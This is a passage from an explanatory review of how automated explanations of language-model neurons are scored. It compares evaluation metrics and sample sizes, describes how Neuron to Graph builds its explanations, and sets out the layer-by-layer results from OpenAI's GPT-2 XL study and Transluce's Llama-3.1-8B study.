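Writing new texts to fit the explanation solves this problem, because about half of the test texts for "2000 and 2001" would then contain "2001". But precision is then measured on phrases the model wrote, where a rare phrase counts as much as a common one, so it can differ a lot from precision on ordinary text.

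Oikarinen and colleagues warn that studies can also mislabel ordinary texts. Some studies count generated texts as fitting the explanation and assume that a set of ordinary texts doesn't fit it, though some of those ordinary texts do. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated texts to measure precision and ordinary texts to measure recall, then combining the two in F1, as Huang and colleagues did.

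Recall alone takes little work to measure, since a judge only has to read texts on which the neuron fires. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as a main reason why studies with paid human judges have usually measured only recall. But recall doesn't penalize an explanation for being too broad, so "any word" would have perfect recall.

### Averaging over many neurons

Studies usually report an average over many neurons, and the average F1 can depend on whether F1 is computed before or after averaging. Suppose one explanation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. Each has an F1 of 0.18, so the average F1 is also 0.18. But the average precision and average recall are both 0.55, so the F1 computed from those averages is 0.55.

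The average of the neurons' F1 scores is never higher than the F1 score calculated from their average precision and recall. The gap is large when some explanations are much too narrow and others much too broad, because these errors cancel out in the averages but still lower each neuron's F1 score. Foote and colleagues compute F1 for each neuron before averaging, so their average F1 can't be calculated from their average precision and recall.

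Researchers could also add up the counts for all neurons before computing precision and recall, but neurons that fire often would then dominate the result. If an explanation never predicts firing, its precision is zero divided by zero, and researchers must either record it as 0 or leave it out. Leaving it out raises the average precision compared with recording it as 0.

### F1, correlation and AUROC compared

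F1 requires a yes-or-no answer for each token, so it depends on the threshold and doesn't measure how strongly the neuron fires. Correlation can use the activations themselves, so it suits a model that predicts a number for each token. Predictions that are all half as large as the real activations still get a perfect score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. AUROC measures only whether tokens where the neuron fires get higher predictions than tokens where it doesn't. Its value doesn't depend on how rare firing is, which makes tests easier to compare but can hide a large number of false positives when the neuron rarely fires.

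Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 metrics penalize explanations that are too narrow or too broad. For each neuron, they started with a list of the inputs that fit its correct explanation. In the Missing Labels Test, they removed a random half of the list, as if the explanation were too narrow. In the Extra Labels Test, they added random inputs until the list was twice as long, as if the explanation were too broad. A good metric should give the altered list a lower score in both tests. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons.

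For an ideal neuron that fires on one token in a thousand, the formulas give these values:

| Measure | Correct labels | Half of the labels removed | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |

Neither precision nor recall is enough alone, because an explanation that is too narrow can still have high precision and one that is too broad can still have high recall. AUROC barely changes when half of the predicted firings are wrong.

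The researchers ran both tests on ideal neurons and in eight settings with real models. Two of these settings used GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, but only their output units, whose correct explanations are known because each unit stands for one possible next token. Five metrics passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, IoU (intersection over union, which always ranks explanations in the same order as F1) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs for the prediction). Accuracy, AUROC, and precision and recall on their own failed. The same metrics passed and failed when the researchers replaced random labels with real broader or narrower categories of images.

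Correlation passed only when the researchers computed it on a random sample. It failed the Extra Labels Test when half of the sample came from the top-activating inputs. For an ideal neuron that fires on one input in a thousand, doubling the labels lowered this version of the score in only 2.7% of trials, because the sample rarely included the wrongly labelled inputs. The researchers think this explains why GPT-4's explanations could have high simulation scores but much lower F1 scores in the audit by Huang and colleagues.

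Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The results are averages over the eight settings. In one image model, removing half of the labels lowered F1 for only 57% of the units. Cosine similarity passed both tests but performed far worse when the researchers added the same constant to every activation, which doesn't change what a neuron responds to.

Another comparison tested whether each metric scored correct explanations above incorrect ones, for units whose function was known. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of a possible 1, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and F1 (0.81). AUROC scored 0.77, and correlation on the mixed sample scored 0.66. Correlation probably beat F1 because applying a threshold discards information about how strongly a unit responds. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this ranking, since most of the units were in the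 models' final layers and neurons in earlier layers may behave differently.

Correlation is therefore a good way to rank explanations, provided the sample is random or corrected, but it doesn't show what is wrong with a poor one. In the table, an explanation that misses half of the firings has the same correlation and F1 as one whose predictions are wrong half of the time. Distinguishing the two requires reporting both precision and recall.

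### How large a test has to be

Every one of these scores is an estimate from a limited number of texts. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far such an estimate can be from the true value. For accuracy, precision and recall, the error is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no larger than

√( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

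Here *n* is the number of cases that the measure actually uses. For accuracy, that is the whole test. For recall, it is the number of times the neuron fires, and for precision the number of times the explanation predicts firing. (Yan and colleagues use the two names the other way round.)

Estimating precision or recall to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 cases, and estimating it to within 0.05 requires 738. Researchers would need about 185,000 random tokens to see the "bank" neuron fire 185 times. They would need about 32,000 to get 185 predicted firings, because "places near water" predicts firing more often than the neuron fires. A test of 10,000 random tokens would contain only about ten firings, which leaves a margin of 0.43 on recall. The margin on accuracy, the least informative measure, would be 0.014.

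Yan and colleagues found the same in simulations. Accuracy had the smallest errors throughout. When the concept in the explanation appeared in only one input in a thousand, the errors for precision and AUROC were much larger than those for recall.

The formula gives a worst case, and for a recall near 0.8 the usual margin is a little over half as large. But the formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten firings in one article are weaker evidence than ten in different articles, so a test on tokens may need more text than the formula gives. Yan and colleagues ran their experiments on synthetic data and image models, but the formula doesn't depend on the kind of input.

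Researchers need a larger test when they score many explanations on the same texts and keep the best, because the winner may have scored well by luck. Keeping the error within 0.1 for 1,000 explanations at once takes 530 cases, compared with 185 for one. Testing the winner on new texts avoids the need for these extra cases.

A small change in the test data can also change which explanation a neuron gets. Yan and colleagues resampled the images used to label neurons in ResNet-50, an image model, 100 times. On average, a neuron got its most common label in 67% of the runs with one labelling method and 79% with another.

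Averages over many neurons are more reliable than scores for single neurons. Huang and colleagues generate 20 phrases per explanation, which leaves a margin of error of about 0.3 on one neuron's precision, but they average over 300 neurons. When comparing layers, the number of neurons per layer also matters. In their first version, Foote and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from each layer. If the standard deviation of recall across neurons were 0.3, the average recall of two layers would have to differ by about 0.12 before the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

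## How does Neuron to Graph explain a neuron, and what did it find at each layer?

Neuron to Graph (N2G) explains a neuron with a set of token patterns, such as the word *except* after *everyone*. A program can run these patterns on any text and predict whether the neuron fires on each token. Foote and colleagues published two versions of the method in April and May 2023 and used both to compare the layers of a small transformer.

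### Building the graph

N2G builds a graph for each neuron from ten of the texts that activate the neuron most strongly. Foote and colleagues took these texts, each 1,024 tokens long, from Neuroscope, a website that lists the top 20 texts for every neuron in a range of models.

One example from Neuron to Graph is a neuron in layer 1 of a six-layer model (layers are numbered from 0). It fires on "except" when one of a few other words comes before it. The steps below follow the May version, but the sentences and activations are invented. Suppose one of the ten texts contains "The building was quiet, and everyone except Maria had gone home", and the activation on "except" is 8, the neuron's maximum.

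The program first finds the token with the highest activation, called the pivot, which here is "except". It discards everything after the pivot, since later tokens can't affect its activation, and runs the model on the pivot alone. It then puts back the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half of its original value. If "except" alone gives 2 and "everyone except" gives 6, the program stops with two of the 1,024 tokens, because 6 is more than half of the original 8.

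The next step measures how much each remaining token matters. The program replaces one token at a time with a meaningless padding token and compares the activation on the pivot before and after:

importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked / original activation)

If masking the token "everyone" lowers the activation from 6 to 1, the token's importance is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If masking a token doesn't change the activation, its importance is 0. In April, Foote and colleagues counted a token as important if it scored above 0.75, a threshold they chose by trial.

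This formula comes from the April paper. The May paper inverts the ratio, dividing the original activation by the masked one. That is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text describes a token as necessary context if masking it makes the activation much lower. The inverted formula would give "everyone" an importance of 1 − 6/1, or −5, and would divide by zero if masking reduced the activation to zero.

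Ten texts are unlikely to contain every word that has the same effect as "everyone", so the program generates more texts. It masks each important context token and has DistilBERT, a small language model trained to fill in blanks, suggest replacements. (The April version used BERT, the larger, slower model that DistilBERT is based on.) For the gap before "except", the suggestions might include "nobody" and "usually". The program runs each new sequence through the original model and keeps it if the activation on the pivot is more than half its value before the replacement. If "nobody except" gives 5 and "usually except" gives 1, it keeps only "nobody except".

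As the May paper describes this step, the program replaces only tokens before the pivot, so it can find new contexts for "except" but can't detect that the neuron also fires on "besides".

Finally, the program stores the sequences in a trie, a tree in which each path represents one sequence. Each path runs from the last token to the first, so "except" is at the top, with "everyone" and "nobody" on separate branches below it. Any unimportant token becomes an "ignore" node, which matches any token. At the end of each path, the program records the activation as a fraction of the neuron's maximum: 6/8, or 0.75, for "everyone except" and 5/8, or 0.63, for "nobody except".

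### Predicting when the neuron fires

To predict the neuron's activation on a token in a new text, the program checks whether the token is at the top of the trie. If it is, the program reads backwards through the text and compares each preceding token with the branches. When it reaches the end of a path, it predicts the activation recorded there. If several paths match, it predicts the highest value, and if none match, it predicts 0.

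In "There was nobody except the cat", the program finds "except", then "nobody", and predicts 0.63. In "The lights were off except one", it finds "except", but "off" is not on any branch, so it predicts 0.

An ignore node matches exactly one token, so the important tokens must be the same distance apart as in the example the path came from. If the program learned a path from "everyone here except", in which "here" was unimportant, the path would also match "everyone else except" but not "everyone in the office except".

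The graph shown to readers leaves out these distances. To draw it, Foote and colleagues remove the ignore nodes and merge identical tokens at the same depth. A reader who sees an arrow from "everyone" to "except" would probably expect the neuron to fire in "everyone in the office except" too. The graph therefore describes a broader set of inputs than the trie, and the published scores apply to the trie.

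Graphs suit polysemantic neurons because a graph doesn't have to reduce a neuron's behavior to a single summary. One neuron's graph has three unconnected parts, which match a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top".

The graphs are less suited to rules that don't depend on particular tokens. Foote and colleagues searched the graphs for tokens that appear both as pivots and as context, and found a neuron that seems to fire on any sequence that repeats an earlier one, whatever the words are. A short English sentence can state that rule, but the graph can only list repetitions that occurred in the texts. The April paper also reports that N2G appears to work better for neurons that respond to syntax, such as the closing brackets of an "if" statement in code, than for neurons that respond to meaning.

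### Testing all 18,432 neurons

The test model has six layers with 3,072 neurons each. It uses softmax linear units (SoLU), a non-linear function that Elhage and colleagues designed to make neurons easier to interpret. For every neuron, Foote and colleagues built a graph from ten of the 20 texts that activated it most and tested the graph on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. Building all the graphs took about 48 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron.

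For comparison, they made two simple lookup tables for each neuron from the same ten texts:

- The token lookup stores the highest activation seen on each token and predicts that value wherever the token appears. It ignores context entirely.
- The n-gram lookup stores each token together with the five tokens before it, and predicts firing only when they match.

The May paper states that the scores cover only the tokens on which the neuron fired. If that were literally true, every precision score would be 1, because a false positive can occur only on a token where the neuron does not fire. The scores in the table are well below 1, so they must be ordinary precision and recall for predicted firings. Each score is an average over all the neurons in a layer.

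| Layer | Precision: N2G | Precision: token lookup | Precision: n-gram lookup | Recall: N2G | Recall: token lookup | Recall: n-gram lookup | F1: N2G | F1: token lookup | F1: n-gram lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
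| 3 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

N2G has the highest F1 in every layer, but its F1 falls by almost half between layer 0 and layer 5. Nearly all of the drop happens between layers 1 and 4. N2G's lead over the better of the two lookups also shrinks, from 0.15 in layer 0 to 0.09 in layer 5.

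Mean precision, the share of predicted firings that are correct, falls by 43%, from 0.67 in layer 0 to 0.38 in layer 5. Mean recall falls by only 19%, from 0.84 to 0.68.

These averages understate how much worse the graphs become in later layers. In layer 0, the average F1 is 0.07 lower than the F1 calculated from average precision and average recall, and the gap widens steadily to 0.12 in layer 5. Such a gap arises when some graphs are too broad and others too narrow, so the graphs for neurons in later layers seem to err further in both directions.

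### Unfamiliar tokens or unfamiliar contexts?

Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons becoming more complex in later layers. In their account, early neurons respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts, while later ones often respond to abstract concepts that many different tokens can express. A typical graph from layer 0 has a few pivots, each needing at most one earlier token. Their example from layer 3 has a long, intricate set of contexts related to software licences. Ten texts would then cover less of what a later neuron responds to. They take the fall in recall as a sign of this and propose collecting more texts for each neuron.

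The token lookup's recall can be used to check this account. Recall here is the share of a neuron's firings in the test texts that occur on tokens it also fired on in the other ten texts. It falls only from 0.89 to 0.81 in the last layer, where about four in five firings are still on familiar tokens. It should have fallen much further if the main problem were that neurons in later layers fire on a wider range of tokens.

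The lookup's precision, however, falls from 0.45 in layer 0 to 0.20 in layer 5. Precision here is how often a neuron fires when a token it has fired on before appears again. The harder task in later layers is therefore to predict which occurrences of a familiar token the neuron will fire on, which depends on context. Some of the fall could also come from differences in how often neurons fire, which neither paper reports by layer. High recall may also be partly due to common words, because if a neuron has fired on "the" in one text, the lookup will predict firing on every "the" in the others.

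N2G's recall falls by 0.16 between layer 0 and layer 5. The May version can predict firing only on tokens that were pivots in the ten texts. The lookup also contains those tokens, so its recall is in effect an upper limit for N2G's. That limit falls by 0.08, which accounts for about half of N2G's fall. The rest comes from firings on tokens in the lookup that the graph misses, mostly because either the stored contexts don't match or the token fired in the ten texts but was never the pivot.

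The proposed remedy of using more texts would help with recall, which fell less than precision, but it can't remove false positives. Each new text adds paths to the trie, and the program predicts the highest value among all matching paths, so extra paths can add predicted firings but can't cancel any.

In April, Foote and colleagues gave a separate reason for the lower precision: the graphs may over-generalise and miss nuances of context. Results from the n-gram lookup support this even in layer 0, the first layer. The lookup's precision there is 0.97, so the last six tokens nearly always contain the context that determines whether the neuron activates. N2G's precision in the same layer is only 0.67, so it discards useful context from nearby tokens.

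The importance threshold may be partly responsible. If the May version kept the April threshold, a context token becomes an ignore node unless masking it removes at least three quarters of the activation. Suppose a neuron depends about equally on four earlier words. Masking any one of them may remove only a quarter of the activation, so the program treats all four as unimportant. The resulting path contains only the pivot token and ignore nodes, so it predicts that the neuron will fire on the pivot token after almost any text. The same would happen with any neuron that adds up small contributions from many words.

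Still, the context that N2G keeps becomes more useful with depth. N2G's precision is about 1.5 times that of the token lookup in layer 0 and 1.9 times in layer 5.

The n-gram lookup also gives the clearest evidence in the table that later neurons depend on tokens further back. Its precision falls from 0.97 to 0.86 in layer 5, where about one in seven of its predictions is wrong even though the same six tokens made the neuron fire before. In some of these cases the activation may be just below the threshold, but in the rest it must depend on something earlier in the text.

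The lookup table's recall doubles from 0.13 to 0.26. Foote and colleagues think this is because later neurons need longer and more specific contexts, whereas early neurons often need fewer than five preceding tokens. An early neuron that needs only "everyone except" will fire on that phrase after many different preceding words, and a table of six-token sequences will miss most of these cases.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that later neurons respond to abstract concepts in many wordings, since such neurons should rarely fire on the same six tokens twice. Perhaps some later neurons fire on passages that recur word for word. Software licences, the subject of the layer 3 example, are a likely case because programmers copy them between projects. Most of the increase in recall occurs in the last layer, where it rises from 0.16 to 0.26, so it may reflect something particular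 to that layer rather than a general effect of depth.

Repeated passages also make the test easier. The n-gram lookup's recall shows that, for an average neuron, 13% to 26% of firings in the test texts are on sequences that also made the neuron fire in the texts used to build the graph. N2G would probably score lower on firings in entirely new wording, and the difference could be largest in layer 5.

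### The April sample

The April test used the same model and the same split of texts, but only 50 random neurons per layer. The table gives its scores for firing tokens.

| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

These scores show the same pattern as in May, with precision falling further than recall. On silent tokens, precision and F1 are 1.0 in every layer, and recall is 0.99 or 1.0. These scores stay high even where most predicted firings are wrong, because silent tokens vastly outnumber the false positives.

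Precision is higher in April than in May in all six layers, by 0.02 to 0.07. With 50 neurons per layer, a difference of this size could be due to chance in any one layer, but because it goes the same way in all six, a change to the method may also have contributed. In April, the program predicted the activation stored on the longest matching path, whereas in May it predicted the highest activation stored on any matching path. Under the May rule, the program can predict firing from a short path even when a longer, more specific path stores a weak activation.

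### How activation shrinks as context is removed

Foote and colleagues also directly measured how much context neurons need. They took top-activating texts for 100 neurons in each layer, gradually removed the tokens before the pivot, and recorded how the activation on the pivot changed. In early layers, the last few tokens are enough to produce most of the activation. In later layers, neurons on average need many more preceding tokens to reach the same share of their full activation.

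The average changes smoothly, but a single neuron's activation usually jumps when the text includes a particular important token and otherwise changes little. One neuron in layer 4 needs the five tokens that spell "category: reptiles" and, earlier in the text, the fragment "idae", which ends scientific family names such as "Gekkonidae", the geckos. The distance to "idae" can vary, and both the activation and the measured importance spike wherever it occurs.

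This neuron responds to specific tokens that can be far apart, so it needs a long context, but it doesn't clearly respond to an abstract concept. The drawn graph describes it well because it leaves out the distances between tokens. The trie, however, can match "idae" only at distances that occurred in the ten texts or the variants generated from them. N2G can therefore miss firings of a neuron in a later layer even when it has identified the right tokens.

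*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) gives slight evidence of the same tendency in a larger model, Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers. The paper describes a search for prompts that strongly activate chosen neurons. A neuron in layer 2 responded to tokens near the end of its prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 responded to earlier context. These are only three neurons, and the search ran once for each.

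Some later neurons have simple graphs. Foote and colleagues compared the graphs of all pairs of neurons and found 60 pairs whose pivots and context tokens both overlapped by more than 90%. In one pair, a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4 had identical graphs, and the researchers conclude that the two behave identically. But the graphs in layer 4 have an average precision of only 0.39, so two neurons could share a graph and still fire on different texts.

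### One small model and its strongest activations

Foote and colleagues chose a SoLU model because its neurons are more likely to respond to only one thing. They predicted, but did not test, that N2G would capture less of what neurons do in ordinary transformers, where polysemantic neurons are more common, and that the decline with depth would be more pronounced in larger models.

The scores also describe only the strongest activations, as the April paper acknowledges. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) reports that Neuroscope selected the top texts for models of this kind from 2 billion tokens. That is almost 2 million texts of 1,024 tokens, so a neuron's top 20 are about one in every 100,000 texts. Precision on ordinary text could be quite different.

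DeepDecipher also comes closest to extending the test. It is a website and programming interface for browsing neurons, and users can search its N2G graphs by token. For example, of the eight neurons that respond to "apple", five are about the company, two are about the fruit and one is ambiguous. At publication, it offered N2G graphs only for the same type of six-layer SoLU model, with graphs for 24 other models planned. Garde and colleagues reported no new precision or recall scores.

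The project's documentation, also called *DeepDecipher*, lists the six-layer model as having about 42 million parameters and GPT-2 XL as having 35 times as many. It also shows an N2G score of 0.56 for a GPT-2 XL neuron, but this appears to illustrate the output format rather than report a result.

Later researchers have mostly applied N2G to sparse autoencoder features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used an improved version because measuring precision with GPT-4 was too expensive. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used N2G to look for patterns in features that represent whole steps of reasoning. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published layer-by-layer test of N2G on the neurons of a larger or newer model.

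## Do explanations written by language models also get worse with depth?

Neuron to Graph can predict firing only on tokens from its example texts, whereas a written explanation such as "places in Canada" also covers towns that never appeared in them. If Neuron to Graph did worse in later layers only because its patterns are rigid, explanations written by a language model should decline less there.

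The two largest studies had different results. In OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, explanations written by GPT-4 also got worse with depth. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the interpretability research organisation Transluce, reports that scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell over the first third of the layers and then rose again.

### How GPT-4 explains a neuron and scores the result

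Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 as an explainer, to write an explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, and as a simulator, to predict the neuron's activations on other texts from that explanation. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each.

They first ran text through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, who reused OpenAI's code, describe this text in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) as 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens and their activations, and wrote a short explanation.

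GPT-4 then received the explanation and a new excerpt without activations, and predicted the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prediction is an average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives each one. If GPT-4 gives 8 a probability of 70% and 9 a probability of 30%, the prediction is 8.3.

The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the test tokens. It needs no threshold for firing. Suppose the hypothetical riverside neuron has the explanation "the word *bank*", and count each word as one token:

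| Test text | Real activations | Predicted activations |
|---|---|---|
| Anglers lined the muddy bank | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 |
| The robbers fled from the bank | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 |

On the first text alone, the explanation scores 1, because correlation ignores the difference in scale between 8 and 10. With both texts, the same explanation scores 0.67, so the score depends heavily on the choice of test texts.

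### Random text against top-activating text

Bills and colleagues scored explanations in two ways. One score uses only random text. The other, called top-and-random, mixes top-activating excerpts with random ones.

Random text shows how the neuron behaves in ordinary use, but most neurons activate too rarely for a small random sample to be representative (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). If the sample contains no strong activations, the score depends on how well the explanation predicts small variations in weak activations, which GPT-4 never saw when it wrote the explanation.

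The second problem is that a polysemantic neuron may have no short, accurate explanation. Top-and-random scoring penalizes incomplete explanations less than random-only scoring does. If a neuron responds strongly to one thing and weakly to twenty others, an explanation of the strong response can score well on the mix of top and random excerpts but badly on random text alone. As described earlier, however, a handful of random excerpts will seldom contain the cases that show an explanation to be too broad.

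### Scores across the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL

Atkinson and Feucht report that scores on random text are low and get lower with depth. They describe the top-and-random scores as more encouraging, but the average that Choi and colleagues quote from the OpenAI study is only 0.151. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so an explanation that scores 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in its neuron's activations, and one that scores 0.8 accounts for 64%. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons that scored at least 0.8, about one in 300, and describes most of them as not very interesting.

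The best-explained neurons are concentrated near the input. Lee and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and counted them by layer. Most were in the first few layers, with a marked peak in layer 1 (counting from 0). If depth made no difference, each layer would have about 21.

The top 1,000 neurons show little about the typical neuron, but the average score in layer 10 helps. Bills and colleagues reported an average of 0.147 for that layer's neurons, which they used as the comparison in a search for directions that are easier to explain than neurons. This is almost exactly the average for the whole model, although layer 10 is only about a fifth of the way through. If scores fell at a steady rate from the first layer to the last, they would reach the average near the middle, around layer 24. So the typical neuron's score probably falls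 mostly in the very early layers, and the remaining layers differ less from one another. This assumes that Bills and colleagues calculated both averages in the same way.

OpenAI's researchers also compared GPT-4's explanations with a lookup table that stores the neuron's average activation on each token and ignores context. In a third variant, GPT-4 explained the neuron from the top entries of that table instead of from whole excerpts. Such a table should do best where neurons respond to particular tokens. In the Neuron to Graph test, the F1 score of a similar table fell by half between the first layer and the last. The comparison also helped them find neurons that depend on context, such as one that responds to similes, because these neurons score well with an explanation and badly with the table.

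Explanations scored much lower when the model being explained was larger. OpenAI suggests this may be because larger models generally have more later layers, which are harder to explain.

In August 2023, OpenAI reported an error in the data in a note added to the project's code repository (reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms). The researchers had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of the non-linear function *f*, so all the activations behind the explanations and scores were slightly wrong. In GPT-2 Small, the median error was 0.009, and 1% of values were off by more than 0.08. Errors this small are unlikely to have caused the fall with depth, though they matter more for neurons whose activations are always weak.

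### What the explainer reads

A list with one number after every token is long and hard to read. Lee and colleagues tested whether this format made GPT-4's explanations worse by trying four others. They drew the same number of neurons from each of the 48 layers and always used GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The table gives the average simulation scores for random neurons.

| What the explainer receives | GPT-3.5 as explainer | GPT-4 as explainer |
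|---|---|---|
| Every token with its activation (OpenAI's format) | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Plain text, then a list of the strongly activating tokens | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Text with those tokens in brackets | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Text with brackets, then the list | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Text with brackets, then the list with activations | 0.109 | 0.122 |

Plain text with a list raised GPT-3.5's score by 30% and used less than half as many tokens. For GPT-4, the format made no significant difference. Choi and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o-mini, another small explainer, did better with highlighted tokens than with OpenAI's format. They also found that one worked example in the prompt was better than several, and that asking the model to reason step by step lowered the scores. They suspect that extra examples and step-by-step reasoning both made the explanations less varied, but this doesn't explain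 why extra examples also lowered scores when the model wrote only one explanation.

Lee and colleagues also explained a second set of neurons, all with a score above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. With GPT-4 as the explainer and OpenAI's own format, the new scores averaged only 0.23. Part of the drop is due to the weaker simulator, and part is because some neurons had scored above 0.35 by chance. But five of the researchers looked at the activations of neurons from this set and gave the GPT-4 explanations an average rating of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. People can evidently find an explanation convincing even when predictions based on it correlate only weakly with the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues later found frequent errors even among the explanations with the highest scores.

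### Keeping the best of 25 explanations

Choi and colleagues used OpenAI's method but had the explainer write many explanations for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. They did this for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each.

Their texts came from web pages and conversations with chatbots. Since activations in Llama can be strongly positive or strongly negative, every neuron got two explanations, one for each direction. The two can be related. For example, one neuron's most positive activations are on mentions of the east coast of the United States, and its most negative are on places along the west coast.

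For each direction, the explainer wrote 25 candidate explanations from varying selections of 10 to 20 top-activating texts, so that the candidates would differ. The simulator then scored every candidate on 25 new texts, 20 of them top-activating and five random.

The five candidate explanations for one neuron in layer 31, the last layer, vary widely in score. The best describes word fragments containing "ab", as in "stab" and "CAB", and scored 0.86. Another mentions capital letters, especially A and B, and scored 0.28. A third, about stability and reliability, scored 0.08. Words like "stable" do activate the neuron, but because of their letters and not their meaning. The other two are vague phrases about technical terms and scored 0.04 or less. The average is 0.25, so someone who asked for a single explanation would most likely have concluded that the neuron is hard to explain.

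Generating more candidate explanations brings smaller and smaller gains. Choi and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, so that it would write good ones more often. The trained model did as well with 50 candidates as the untrained model did with 150.

Choosing the explanation with the highest of 25 scores favours explanations that scored well by chance. To measure this effect, the researchers tested the chosen explanations for 100 random neurons on new texts. The scores were only 0.04 lower on average.

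### A simulator trained for the job

Each neuron had 25 candidate explanations for each direction, which made almost 23 million explanations to score. Prompted simulators must be large models to score explanations well, so they are far too slow for this many. Choi and colleagues instead trained a small simulator, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself.

They trained it to predict each token's activation, on a scale from 0 to 10, using explanations and texts paired with the real activations. They trained the first version on randomly chosen candidate explanations, many of them poor. That version was good enough to pick the best candidate for each of 2,000 other neurons, and they trained a second version on those. Writing and scoring the explanations cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

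On 100 neurons, the same explanations scored an average of 0.61 with the trained simulator and 0.38 with a Llama model almost nine times its size that was not trained for the task. Some of the difference arises because the trained simulator is better at the task. But Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator can also learn links between wording and activations that no human reader would see, so an explanation can score well without being informative to people.

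### A fall, then a rise

In Llama, the average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11, then rises. Choi and colleagues got a similar curve with two other explainers: GPT-4o-mini, which they had not trained for the task, and a version of Llama that they had trained to write explanations. The shape therefore doesn't depend on one explainer, though all three curves rely on the same trained simulator.

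Scores within each layer were also distributed differently than in OpenAI's results. The most common score was close to 0 in most layers of GPT-2 XL, but near 0.5 or higher in Llama.

In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the scores have two peaks, so the average summarizes these layers poorly. If half of the neurons scored 0.8 and the other half 0.3, the average would be 0.55, a score that no neuron had. The average can also rise from one layer to the next because the well-explained group has grown, even if neither group has become easier to explain.

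Choi and colleagues don't say what separates the two groups. Many neurons may have a clear meaning in only one direction, and their explanations for the other direction may make up the lower peak. Or these layers may contain some neurons tied to a recognisable word or topic, such as the "ab" neuron, and others with no simple description. This second possibility also fits the evidence that some neurons near the output respond to word fragments again.

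### Compared with a human expert

A low score can mean that the neuron is hard to explain or that the explainer did badly. To separate the two, Choi and colleagues had one of their own researchers explain 100 random neurons from all layers. They chose the researcher who had scored highest among four experts in a trial. The researcher spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron, could check drafts with the simulator, and wrote three explanations per neuron on average.

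| Simulator | Automatic explanations | Human explanations | Neurons on which the automatic one won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Untrained | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

This result reverses OpenAI's 2023 finding that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people. However, the comparison favored the automatic method, which had 25 attempts and was scored by a trained simulator that had learned from explanations in much the same style as the automatic ones. With the untrained simulator, which removes the second advantage, the automatic explanations still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

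The person and the program tended to do well and badly on the same neurons. A human expert would therefore probably also struggle in the layers around layer 11, so the low scores there are probably not due to GPT-4o-mini alone. The test included only about three neurons per layer, too few to show how the scores of human explanations change with depth.

### Learned factors in BERT

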